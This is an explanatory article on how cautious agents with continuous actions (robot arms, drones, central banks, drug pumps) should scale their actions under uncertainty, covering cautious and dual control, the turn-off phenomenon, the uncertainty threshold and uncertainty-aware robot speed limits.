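# Choosing how hard, how fast and how much: caution in agents with continuous actions

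## What changes when an action is a quantity rather than a choice from a list?

A continuous action consists of one or more real numbers: the torque at each joint of a robot arm, the speed of a car, the rate at which a pump infuses a drug. A discrete action is an item on a finite list, such as a move in chess. Both kinds are studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, and in control theory, the older engineering discipline of steering machines and processes. Either kind of agent will eventually meet a situation for which it has no data, and designers usually want it to be cautious when that happens. An agent with discrete actions can be cautious by picking a safe item from its list, but one with continuous actions has to decide how large an action to take. The common advice to take a smaller action is right only some of the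 time.

### The basic terms

A robot arm with seven joints might have to put a full cup on a shelf. Its state is a complete description of the situation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, gives a robot's joint angles and velocities as an example, and here the state also includes the cup's position. An action is seven torques, one for each joint, and a policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number such as +1 for a cup on the shelf or −1 for a spill. Its goal is to maximize its return, the sum of its rewards over time.

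The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. With the cup just above the shelf, V might be 0.9, while Q might be 0.95 for lowering the cup gently and −0.8 for slamming it down. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better it is to take action a in state s than to follow the policy.

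Most methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ at each step, which sets how far ahead the agent looks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, estimates that a γ of 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. At that setting, a harm that appears ten minutes after the action counts for almost nothing. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they use costs instead of rewards.

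An agent with a short list of actions can compute Q for each one and take the action with the highest value. An agent controlling an arm with seven joints has to choose seven real numbers, and it can't compute Q for every combination. Limiting each joint to a few settings produces a list, but a long one. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) calculate that even three settings per joint (a fixed torque one way, none, the same torque the other way) give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Their method trains one neural network to estimate Q and another to output the torques directly, and it adjusts the second network to raise the estimated Q.

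### Unfamiliar states, actions and responses

A robot arm can encounter something new in three ways. It may be in an unfamiliar state, with a shelf higher than any in its data. It may evaluate an unfamiliar action in a familiar state, such as applying twice the largest torque it has tried, with the usual cup and shelf. Or a familiar action in a seemingly familiar state may produce an unfamiliar response, because someone has filled the cup with sand or the elbow joint has lost its grease.

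Research on offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, has concentrated on unfamiliar actions. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, argued that unfamiliar states had received too little attention, although they also lead to uncontrolled behaviour. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, add a useful test, which is to check whether anything in the world has changed. If a policy proposes torques that the recordings barely cover, the world is the same and the gap is in the data, whereas if the same torque in the same state produces a different result, the dynamics have changed. No single method did best under all the kinds of change they examined, so a robot that copes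 with unfamiliar starting positions may still fail with an unusually heavy cup.

A change in how the system responds to actions is probably the hardest of these to notice, since everything can look normal until the agent moves. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for novelty detectors, imitates a change in mass, friction or motor strength by multiplying each step's change of state by a fixed factor. In a harder version, the factor applies only on steps when the agent takes one particular action. The resulting anomalies look scattered to a detector that uses only states, but a detector that also uses actions finds the same anomaly each time the agent takes that action. Such changes are a problem for cautious agents because an agent that holds still to be safe learns nothing about how the system now responds.

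An agent can be uncertain about an outcome for two reasons. One is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which more data will not remove. For example, the same torque moves the arm a little differently each time because friction varies. The other is lack of data, or epistemic uncertainty, which is the kind that novelty brings. The agent may not know the weight of the cup, but one lift would settle it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the boundary between the two depends on the model. The effect of damp air on the arm's joints is noise if the arm has no humidity sensor, but the agent can learn that effect once the arm has one.

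More data will not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although the textbook definition says it will. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this depends on where the data come from. In Young's construction, a hidden coin flip determines what happens at location 1 but has no influence at location 0, and all the training data come from location 0. A million such samples leave the uncertainty about location 1 unchanged, but a single sample from location 1 removes it. Gentle pushes can be like location 0 and hard pushes like location 1. If the outcome of a hard push depends on something that has no effect on gentle pushes, such as a hairline crack in the shelf bracket, the arm can push gently for years without learning any more about pushing hard. Young also shows that disagreement among several separately trained networks, the usual practical measure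 of epistemic uncertainty, can fall to zero while the real uncertainty remains unchanged.

### Caution with a list

The plainest way to make a list-based agent cautious is to give it an item that means "do nothing", the null action, and have it fall back on that item when in doubt. (Impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world, often use the same item as their point of comparison.)

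The agent can also ask a person for help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this can work even where some mistakes are irreversible. Their agent records the states in which a human mentor has shown it what to do. When its default method proposes an action, the agent finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took that same action. If that state is more than a set distance from the current one, the agent hands the decision to the mentor. Under the proof's assumptions, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

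The proof assumes a finite list of actions, and one term in the bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of that list. More importantly, the algorithm treats actions as unrelated labels, so it learns nothing about a torque of 5.1 newton-metres from a mentor's demonstration of 5.0. If the algorithm were applied unchanged to real-valued torques, the agent would ask a question at practically every step.

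Designers can also remove risky actions from the list. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that check actions against a model of the system. Some restrict the agent to safe actions from the start, some replace an unsafe action with a known safe one, and some substitute the closest safe action. The last approach needs a measure of distance between actions, which a list may lack. We can tell which of two braking forces is closer to a third, but not whether "sound the horn" or "change lane" is closer to "brake".

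### Order, units and repetition

Quantities have an order, so between any proposed torque and zero torque there are milder versions of the same action. The agent can always choose one of these instead of applying the full torque or none.

Choosing from a finely divided, ordered list is effectively choosing a quantity, because the order of the options matters much more than the format of the computer's output. Most current robot models output real numbers. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) instead divided each coordinate of a robot's motion into 512 bins and had the model pick bins, much as a language model picks words. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, their best bin-picking method succeeded in 53.9% of attempts and its real-valued counterpart in 52.7%. The networks also learned similar representations for neighbouring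 bins without being given information about which bins were neighbours.

Because quantities are ordered, they can also be averaged, which can help or harm. A model that Yi and colleagues trained to output one best-fitting number per coordinate tends towards the mean of the demonstrations, which may not match anything a demonstrator did. If half the demonstrators steered left of a vase and half steered right, the average path would hit the vase, making it worse than either demonstrated path.

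Quantities also have units, and "small" means nothing without them. The arm in *Learning to Grasp on the Moon from 3D Octree Observations* (2022) takes commands between −1 and 1, where 1 stands for 10 cm of movement or 45 degrees of rotation. A command of 0.1 is therefore 1 cm or 4.5 degrees, and anyone who ranks actions by the size of these numbers implicitly treats the two as equally large. That may suit a gripper holding a stone but be quite wrong for one holding a full cup. Magnitude, the distance of an action from the null action, therefore needs physical units, and where an action mixes several units, someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

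Small actions also add up when they are repeated. The lunar arm gets 2.5 commands a second for up to 40 seconds, so a hundred moves of one centimetre could carry it a metre. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a model, π0, that issues 50 commands a second in batches of 50, so the robot can be committed to up to a second of motion before it observes its surroundings again. Drugs also accumulate when a pump delivers them faster than the body clears them.

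Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, worked out what repetition does to Q. An action that lasts only a short time δt moves the state by an amount proportional to δt, and it earns reward in the same proportion. Hence

Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt),

where O(δt) stands for a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. As the steps get shorter, the values of all actions converge, and in the limit Q holds no information about which action is better. Trouble starts well before the limit, because learned estimates contain errors, and once the errors exceed the tiny differences between actions the ranking is worthless. The remedy of Tallec and colleagues is to learn the advantage divided by δt, which does not vanish.

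The same arithmetic should apply to estimates of harm. A safety check that compares each command separately with a fixed tolerance will pass every step of a push that crushes the cup, provided the steps are short enough. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits that must hold at every instant from limits on a total over time. An agent may need both, because the total can stay low even when the force is briefly very high. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) compared simulated spacecraft that had a few thrust settings, 101 settings or a continuous range. The agents with lists tended to switch rapidly from one setting to another, and in one case the most common commands were zero and full thrust. Such a thruster may have a low average thrust over a minute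 even though it may be at its maximum at any given instant.

### Three shapes of harm

Whether a milder action is safer depends on how harm varies with magnitude. The numbers below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented to illustrate three possible patterns.

| Setting, as a share of the maximum | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: harm rises smoothly | 0 | 6 | 25 | 56 | 100 |
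| Force: harm jumps at a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose: harm is lowest in the middle | 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 100 |

In the speed row, harm grows with the square of speed, as the energy of a moving body does. The force row represents a pane of glass, which holds until it breaks. Limits on a robot's own torques are often similar, and exceeding them even once can damage the hardware irreversibly, according to Kushwaha and colleagues. The dose row represents a medicine that poisons in excess and leaves the illness untreated if the dose is too small. Suppose a cautious agent lowers each setting from 50% to 25%. The harm from speed drops from 25 to 6. The harm from force stays at zero, so the agent gives up half its force for no benefit. The harm from the dose rises from 0 to 25.

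The match between quantities and curves is only approximate. Grip force also has a best middle value, because a weak grip drops the cup. The constraints collected by Kushwaha and colleagues include both a minimum and a maximum altitude for a drone. Their medical example sets only a maximum dose, so a separate limit on the risk of death has to cover the danger of giving too little.

In a new situation the agent does not know where the threshold or the minimum lies, and whether this uncertainty favors a smaller action depends on the curve. If the glass is equally likely to break at any force in the range, the chance of breakage rises steadily with the force, so less force is safer on average even though the true curve is a step. If the best dose is as likely to lie above the agent's estimate as below it, and the curve is symmetrical as in the table, the expected harm is still lowest at the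 estimate, so the uncertainty is no reason to choose a lower dose.

Jumps also undermine reasoning from similar cases, which Plaut and colleagues rely on. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray normally carry much the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, spots of similar size may carry very different risks. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the state would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need this description as long as it can tell when a case is unfamiliar. That seems fair, but the agent's sense of what is unfamiliar must then already reflect where the jump is, and an agent in a new situation may not know that.

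Whether a smaller action is safer depends partly on how its size is measured. Someone has to choose the units, the period over which small actions add up, and the zero from which to measure. Even doing nothing can be dangerous. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a curve will crash.

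## How much less should an agent do when it does not know how strongly its action works?

Suppose the robot arm has put a cup down 10 cm too far to the right and has to push it back. The arm can measure the gap, but it does not know how far a given push will move the cup, which may be empty or full of sand. For a single push, control theory gives an exact answer. The arm should push less hard than it would if it were sure of its best estimate, and even less hard if the estimate is poor. The answer changes when more pushes will follow, because a weak push leaves part of the gap to close later and the arm learns little about the cup from it.

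### The cautious controller

Let y be the error, here 10, and u the push, with negative numbers for pushes to the left. The error after the push is

y′ = y + b·u,

where the multiplier b is the distance the cup moves per unit of push. The agent has an estimate m of this multiplier and a variance P, the expected squared difference between the estimate and the true value. To get the smallest expected squared error, it has to minimise

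E[y′²] = (y + m·u)² + P·u².

The first term is the squared error that would remain if the estimate were exactly right. The second is the price of uncertainty. It grows with the square of the push, because a misjudged multiplier does more damage the harder the agent pushes. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cautious controller:

u = −m·y / (m² + P).

Certainty equivalence, which treats the estimate as the true value, leaves out the second term and gives u = −y/m. The cautious push is therefore the certainty-equivalent push multiplied by m²/(m² + P). In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2025) gives a control law with the same factor for systems with many unknown parameters. The results for the cup, with y = 10 and m = 1, are below.

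| Variance P | Cautious push | Expected squared error | Certainty-equivalent push | Expected squared error | Error if the agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −8 | 20 | −10 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | −5 | 50 | −10 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | −2 | 80 | −10 | 400 | 100 |

An example with two possibilities shows why the smaller push is better. Suppose the cup is equally likely to move 0.5 or 1.5 cm per unit of push, so m = 1 and P = 0.25. A push of −10 leaves the cup either 5 cm short of the mark or 5 cm past it, so the squared error is 25 in both cases. A push of −8 leaves it either 6 cm short or 2 cm past, and the squared errors of 36 and 4 average 20.

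The cautious push beats doing nothing, however large P is, unless m is zero. The certainty-equivalent push is worse than doing nothing once the standard deviation (the square root of P) exceeds the estimate.

Uncertainty about an added disturbance, such as someone bumping the table, leaves the best push unchanged. The error becomes y + b·u + e, where e has mean zero and variance R and is unrelated to b, so the expected squared error rises by R whatever the agent does. This is also why uncertainty about where the best dose lies was no reason to lower the dose, but uncertainty about the drug's strength per milligram would be.

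The formula needs an accurate P, which an agent in a new situation may not have. If the true variance is 4 and the agent believes it is 0.25, it pushes with −8 and the expected squared error is 260, far worse than doing nothing. Overestimating the variance does less harm. An agent that believes 4 when the truth is 0.25 pushes with −2, and its expected squared error is 65 instead of the 20 it could have achieved with the correct variance. An agent that estimates P from the disagreement among networks risks underestimating it, as Young's result implies. When the estimate is near zero, the cautious controller acts almost the same as the certainty-equivalent one.

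### Doing less in economic policy

Brainard (1967) applied this reasoning to economic policy in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. Like the arm, a central bank that raises interest rates to bring down inflation knows only roughly how strongly the rise will work. The Banque de France explains that by raising rates a little less than the average effect would require, a central bank accepts inflation slightly above target to avoid occasional large misses. Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared this to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown potency, as drug trials do.

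Brainard also found that a policymaker with several uncertain instruments should generally use all of them, even to reach a single target. Suppose the arm can tilt the tray under the cup as well as push the cup, and that both methods have m = 1 and P = 1, with unrelated errors. With the push alone, the best action is −5, which gives an expected squared error of 50. With both, the arm should apply about −3.3 of each, which reduces the expected squared error to 33. The total action grows from 5 to 6.7 because errors in the two multipliers partly cancel.

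### When uncertainty calls for a stronger action

Brainard's analysis left room for an exception, which arises when the multiplier and the disturbance vary together. Say the table slopes to the right and may be slippery. On a slippery table each push moves the cup further, but the cup also slides further back. If C is the covariance between b and e (positive when both tend to be high together), the best push becomes

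u = −(m·y + C) / (m² + P).

With P = 1, a covariance of 3 strengthens the cautious push from −5 to −6.5, and any covariance above 10 takes it past the certainty-equivalent −10. The stronger push acts as a hedge because it has the strongest effect when the disturbance is worst. A negative covariance weakens the push.

Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, describes a second exception, which does not depend on covariance. In the model, a government uses spending to close a gap in national income. Uncertainty about how much of the gap would persist into the next period made the best response stronger. Uncertainty about the effect of spending made it weaker, as with the cup, and uncertainty about added shocks left it unchanged.

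A fire of size 10 illustrates the mechanism. Each unit of water always reduces the fire by one unit, and using water costs twice the square of the amount used. The remaining fire is then multiplied by a factor a, and the agent pays for the squared size of the remaining fire both before and after the multiplication. If a is certain to be 1, the best amount of water is 5. Now suppose the remaining fire has a four in five chance of going out and a one in five chance of growing fivefold. The average of a is still 1, but the best amount rises to 7.5, because the uncertain factor multiplies whatever fire the agent leaves, and using less water leaves more of it. Shupp points out that the result depends on the action having a cost. If water were free, the agent would put out the whole fire in either case.

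*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), a survey of the later economics that focuses on monetary policy, dates this exception to work by Craine in 1979. Shupp had found it three years earlier, but for government spending. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, Söderström (2002) confirmed it for a central bank that does not know how persistent inflation is, and found that uncertainty about the other parameters dampens the response. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) used a model of the euro area and likewise concluded that high uncertainty about wages, profits and prices calls for raising interest rates sooner.

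How much an agent should hold back also depends on the criterion it uses to rank actions. Giannoni (2002), as described by the Banque de France, ranked policies by their worst outcome and found that aggressive ones did best. In the two-possibility cup example, a push of −8 can leave the cup 6 cm from the mark, whereas a push of −10 never leaves it more than 5 cm away. The smaller push has the worse worst case because the cup may turn out to be heavy. Shupp's second model, of wage and price controls, also departs from Brainard's rule. Its cost function penalises wage rises that differ from price rises, and for some plausible weights the best response to an uncertain multiplier is a stronger one.

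Caution can also be self-defeating when the people affected anticipate it. According to the Banque de France's summary, Dupraz and colleagues (2023) modelled firms that know the central bank will respond weakly to a shock. The firms expect higher inflation and raise their prices, which adds to the shock. In the limiting case, the bank raises rates as much as it would have without caution, and inflation is further from its target. This objection applies only to agents whose actions people try to predict, so it does not apply to an agent handling a cup.

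### How caution can stop an agent from learning

So far P has been fixed, but a push also provides information about the multiplier. If the disturbance has variance R and all the uncertainties follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the variance after a push u is given by

1/P_new = 1/P + u²/R.

The information gained grows with the square of the push. With m = 1, P = 4 and R = 4, an error of 10 leads to a cautious push of −2, which cuts the variance from 4 to 0.8. An error of 1 leads to a push of −0.2, which cuts the variance only to 3.85. If changing friction then adds 0.5 before the next push, the variance rises to 4.35 and the agent is less certain than when it started. Its next push for the same error is therefore weaker and provides even less information.

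Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, and *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) is an early study devoted to it. In the example, disturbances eventually move the cup so far from its mark that the agent has to make a large push with a poor estimate. According to Ritschel, turn-off is most likely when the multiplier or the action is small, and cautious control is useful for systems with constant or nearly constant parameters but unsuitable for systems that change over time. This limitation is a problem for an agent in a new situation, where the response to its actions may be what has changed.

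Turn-off can be complete from the first step. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) simulates a two-step problem in which the agent's estimate of the multiplier is zero, with a variance of 0.5, so the agent knows that its action probably does something but not in which direction. The cost function also penalizes effort, so both the certainty-equivalent and the cautious rule set the first action to zero, and the average cost was 24.10. A first action of 1.67 lowered the average cost to 17.60, because the agent could see which way the system moved and use that on the second step. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a similar one-variable example, where the expected cost is lowest at two points, one on either side of zero, so a moderate action in either direction is better than doing nothing.

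### Dual control

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum recognised in the early 1960s that the best controller for an uncertain system both steers the system and experiments on it to steer better later. Bar-Shalom and Tse divide the expected cost of an action into three parts. The first is the cost if the estimates are right. The second, a caution term, rises with the size of the action, since a large input through a poorly known multiplier makes the outcome more uncertain. The third, a probing term, falls as the action gets larger, since a large input gives better estimates for the next step.

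Whether caution or the incentive to learn has the larger effect depends on the problem. In five of the seven cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated, the best first action was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one. In one of those five, the average loss was 17.18 under certainty equivalence, 12.53 under a rule that allowed for uncertainty but not for learning, and 12.50 under the optimal rule, so caution alone gave nearly all the benefit. The two exceptions were the case with an estimate of zero and a case with no penalty for errors after the first step. In the latter, the best first action was 0.85, two and a half times the certainty-equivalent 0.34.

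Wieland (2003), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, found a similar pattern for a simulated central bank that learns from the results of its policy. The bank's best policy was typically stronger than Brainard's rule and weaker than certainty equivalence. It was stronger than both only when uncertainty was very high and inflation was close to target. Similar conditions, a large P and a small error, produce turn-off in the cup example.

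*Risk-Sensitive Dual Control* (Dey and Moore, 1997) explains that exact solutions exist only for a handful of very simple systems, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe what the agent knows. Many of the practical approximations start with a cautious controller and add some form of probing (*Adaptive dual control*, 2002). The cup with an error of 1 and a variance of 4, for which the cautious push is −0.2, illustrates the main versions.

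The simplest option is to set a minimum magnitude for the action. With a floor of 0.5, the agent pushes with −0.5, and the variance falls from 4 to 3.2, a larger drop than the friction adds back. The expected squared error, excluding the disturbance, rises from 0.8 to 1.25. Ritschel says that a floor does not prevent turn-off and only adds a perturbation once turn-off has begun.

A designer can instead bound the uncertainty and let the agent work out how hard to push. If the agent had to halve the variance at each step, it would need a push of −1, five times the cautious one. The expected squared error would then be 4, compared with 1 if it did nothing. The agent would accept this much larger error to get information it may need later.

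In the third approach the agent receives a reward for information. One form that Dey and Moore discuss amounts to

u = −m·y / (m² + (1 − w)·P),

where w is the weight on learning. A weight of 0 gives the cautious controller and a weight of 1 gives certainty equivalence. At w = 0.5 and an error of 10, the push is −3.3 instead of −2. Higher weights are dangerous, because the denominator approaches zero. With w = 1.2 the same formula gives a push of −50. The rule also fails where probing matters most, since for any weight below 1 it still prescribes no action when m is zero.

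*Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) avoids choosing the weight by hand. Its controller tries to keep a system at its best operating point without knowing where that point is. The expected squared distance from the point splits into the distance from the predicted optimum and the uncertainty about where the optimum will be after the next measurement. The controller minimises the sum of the two, so it explores to the extent that exploring reduces the expected error.

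Finally, the agent can add probing signals to its cautious action, such as a random sequence of small pushes in both directions. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compared this untargeted noise with exploration directed at particular parameters, and with no deliberate exploration, in a simulated 100-step task. The noise led to slightly better control afterwards, but not enough to make up for the worse control during exploration. Directed exploration performed best over the whole task.

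All of these remedies penalize errors, but none of them rules any error out. That is reasonable for a cup on a wide table, but not when a probing push could break a pane of glass, which cannot be undone. The formulas also assume that one multiplier describes pushes of every size. That assumption fails for a cracked shelf bracket, where gentle probing lowers the calculated P without reducing the real uncertainty about harder pushes.

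### When the estimate is good enough

Caution matters much less once the agent has learned the multiplier well. For the cup with an error of 10 and a variance of 0.01, certainty equivalence has an expected squared error of 1.00 and the cautious controller 0.99. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence Is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved a general version of this for linear systems with quadratic loss. When the estimates are close enough to the truth, the extra loss from treating them as exact is proportional to the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts the extra loss to a quarter.

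Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration Is Optimal for Online LQR*, studied the regret of an agent that learns such a system while controlling it. Regret is the total extra cost compared with a controller that knows the system from the start. Under certainty equivalence with added random noise, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, and no method can make it grow more slowly. These results are compatible with the case for caution because they concern long runs and an agent that already has a way of keeping the system stable. The first few pushes in a new situation, when P is still large, have little effect on the long-run growth rate but may do most of the harm.

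*On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an explicit rule for when to stop experimenting. The agent does not know how the state evolves by itself or whether its input pushes the state forwards or backwards, and it must do well in the worst case. It scores each candidate model against past data. If the best-scoring model reaches a threshold, the agent treats it as true and applies the certainty-equivalent action. Otherwise it adds a random component to its action. The threshold rises with the square of the current deviation from the target, so an agent that is further away needs stronger evidence before it relies on its estimate.

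### The uncertainty threshold

Learning doesn't help if the multiplier takes a new, unrelated value at every step. The uncertainty is then noise, and an unstable system may have so much of it that no choice of magnitude works. *The uncertainty threshold principle* (Athans, Ku and Gershwin, 1977) proved that beyond a certain level of uncertainty, the problem has no solution over an unlimited period.

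The condition follows from the cautious controller. Let the error grow by a factor a at each step unless the agent acts, so that y′ = a·y + b·u. With the best possible push, the expected squared error after one step is

a²·y²·P / (m² + P).

The error stays under control only if the factor multiplying y² is below 1. For a growth factor of 1.5 and m = 1, that means 2.25·P < 1 + P, or P < 0.8. Certainty equivalence requires 2.25·P < 1, so it fails once P reaches 0.44. When P is between 0.44 and 0.8, only an agent that reduces its pushes can stabilise the system.

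Above the threshold, the cautious controller slows the growth of the error but cannot stop it. At P = 1 the expected squared error grows by 12.5% per step, or about tenfold in 20 steps, compared with about 11 million-fold with no action. If the growth factor also varies at random, independently of b, the left-hand side of the condition also includes its variance. A variance of 1 or more in the growth factor therefore makes control impossible even when the agent knows the multiplier exactly.

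Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, showed that when an agent discounts future costs, its optimal policy can still let the error grow without limit. With a discount factor of 0.95 and P = 0.85, the expected squared error in the example grows by 3.4% per step. The discount shrinks later costs faster than the error grows, so the total discounted cost is finite and the policy counts as optimal. Ku and colleagues therefore recommend checking stability separately.

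The threshold also depends on what counts as stable. Ranade and Sahai (2017) showed this in *Control Capacity*, using a measure of how fast a controller can remove uncertainty through an unreliable actuator. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5 or 1.5 at random on each step, and the agent acts before the remaining error grows. If the error must stay bounded in every case, the growth factor has to be below 2, and the agent should push with −y. If only the average squared error must stay bounded, the limit rises to about 2.24 and the right push is −0.8·y. If only the average logarithm of the error must stay bounded, which gives little weight to rare extremes, the agent can handle any growth factor by pushing with −2·y. Half of these pushes remove the error, and the other half double it and reverse its direction before the system multiplies it.

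## Does slowing down in unfamiliar surroundings make a robot safer?

When a drone enters an unfamiliar building, slowing down makes any collision gentler and gives the drone more time to detect an obstacle and steer around it. Unlike the arm with the cup, a drone can usually predict how strongly its actions will work, but not what will be in its way. Experiments support slowing down for robots that learn to avoid fixed obstacles, but unusually slow motion can itself cause failures in recent robots that imitate human demonstrations.

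### Letting uncertainty set the speed

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. Their robots learn to avoid obstacles by hitting some, so the aim was to keep those collisions slow. A neural network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of velocities and outputs a score f. The logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts the score into a collision probability, so a score of −3 means about 5% and 0 means 50%.

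A single network of this kind gives no sign of how little it knows. Kahn and colleagues therefore trained several, each on a random resample of the same data (bootstrapping). Such networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are sparse. Switching off random units at each prediction (dropout) provides further variants cheaply. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the robot uses the pessimistic probability

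p = L(μ + k·σ),

where the designer chooses the multiplier k. The spread has to enter before the conversion to a probability because the logistic curve is flat at both ends. Scores anywhere between −12 and −6 all give probabilities below 0.3%, which would hide the disagreement.

The robot then weighs its task against p times a collision cost that grows with the square of the speed v. In a simplified version, a robot that prefers 1.6 m/s and gives collisions a weight of 4 minimises

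(v − 1.6)² + 4·p·v²,

which is lowest at v = 1.6/(1 + 4p). With a mean score of −3 and k = 2, the speeds are as follows.

| Spread σ | Pessimistic probability p | Chosen speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.34 m/s |
| 1 | 27% | 0.77 m/s |
| 2 | 73% | 0.41 m/s |
| 4 | 99% | 0.32 m/s |

Since p cannot exceed 1, the speed never falls below 0.32 m/s. The cautious controller's push could shrink to almost nothing, but this robot keeps moving and therefore keeps learning, although it has some gentle collisions as a result.

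In simulation, a four-rotor drone had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 m/s using a tiny camera image. With k = 0, it flew close to the desired speed but hit the cylinder at high speed while learning. A positive k made its collisions slower, but when k was too large, the drone was worse at the task by the end of training.

The benefit might have come from general caution instead of the uncertainty estimate. To check, Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread with a constant, which raises the estimated danger equally everywhere. With constants of 0.1, 1 and 10, the drone was no safer and flew worse. With a constant of 100, it was much safer, but its performance fell substantially. Increasing the weight on collisions did not make training safer. This is fairly good evidence that the robot has to slow down selectively, since a robot that is slow everywhere performs worse even in places it already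 knows.

A real quadrotor with a target speed of 1.6 m/s had substantially fewer collisions with k = 2, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to learn and its final performance was worse. A radio-controlled car with k = 1 had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s and drove about as well as the version without uncertainty. The car result is weak evidence because it combines only two runs of each version, with about 15 minutes of driving per run.

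Kahn and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic uncertainty estimate can lead to a catastrophic crash, while an overly pessimistic one leaves the robot "perpetually scared". They suspect that overly pessimistic estimates held back the real quadrotor.

Slowing down also works best when obstacles stay still. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, adapted the method to moving pedestrians and removed speed from the penalty, because slowing or stopping is not always safe. A car that brakes on a highway may be hit from behind, and a stopped robotaxi can be a hazard. Their simulated vehicle chooses among 11 headings and is penalized for the average predicted probability of collision, the variance of that prediction, and the time to its goal. It keeps well away from pedestrians who behave unlike those in its training data, and it had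 fewer collisions than a version that ignored uncertainty. Early in training the penalty on variance is negative, so the vehicle seeks out uncertain situations, much as a dual controller adds probing. This is acceptable in a simulator, where a collision does no damage.

### Keeping within the visible distance

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, doubted that ensembles and dropout give accurate estimates for images very different from the training data. They instead detected novelty with a separate autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those the network has seen, so the robot switches from its learned behaviour to a slower one that is safe without any learning. In familiar kinds of surroundings, the learned behaviour was 50% faster. The robot collects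 training data while it behaves safely, so unfamiliar places can become familiar.

The fallback makes caution all or nothing, whereas Kahn's robot adjusts its speed gradually. But the fallback does not depend on the network that may be wrong. Kahn's robot still relies on its networks to choose its direction, even when their predictions differ and it slows down.

The usual fallback is to stay within what the robot can see. In a doctoral thesis from the same year, Richter, in *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, notes that most practical planners consider only actions within the known parts of the map. For speed, this leads to a rule that needs no novelty detector: the robot must always be able to stop within the distance it knows to be clear. If it reacts after a time t and brakes with deceleration a, its speed has to satisfy

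v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

where d is the clear distance. The first term is the distance it covers before it starts to brake. A car with a reaction time of 0.5 s, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and 20 m of visible road can go at about 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h. If fog cuts the visible distance to 10 m, the limit falls to 8.4 m/s. A strange road and a familiar one get the same limit if the car can see equally far.

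The rule fails if the car overestimates how hard it can brake. On a slippery road where it can only brake at 2 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop within 20 m is 8 m/s. A car that doesn't detect the change and continues at 12.8 m/s needs 47 m to stop. The rule also assumes that nothing moves into the clear space and that the sensors don't mistake an obstacle for empty space, an error that may be more likely when the obstacle is unfamiliar.

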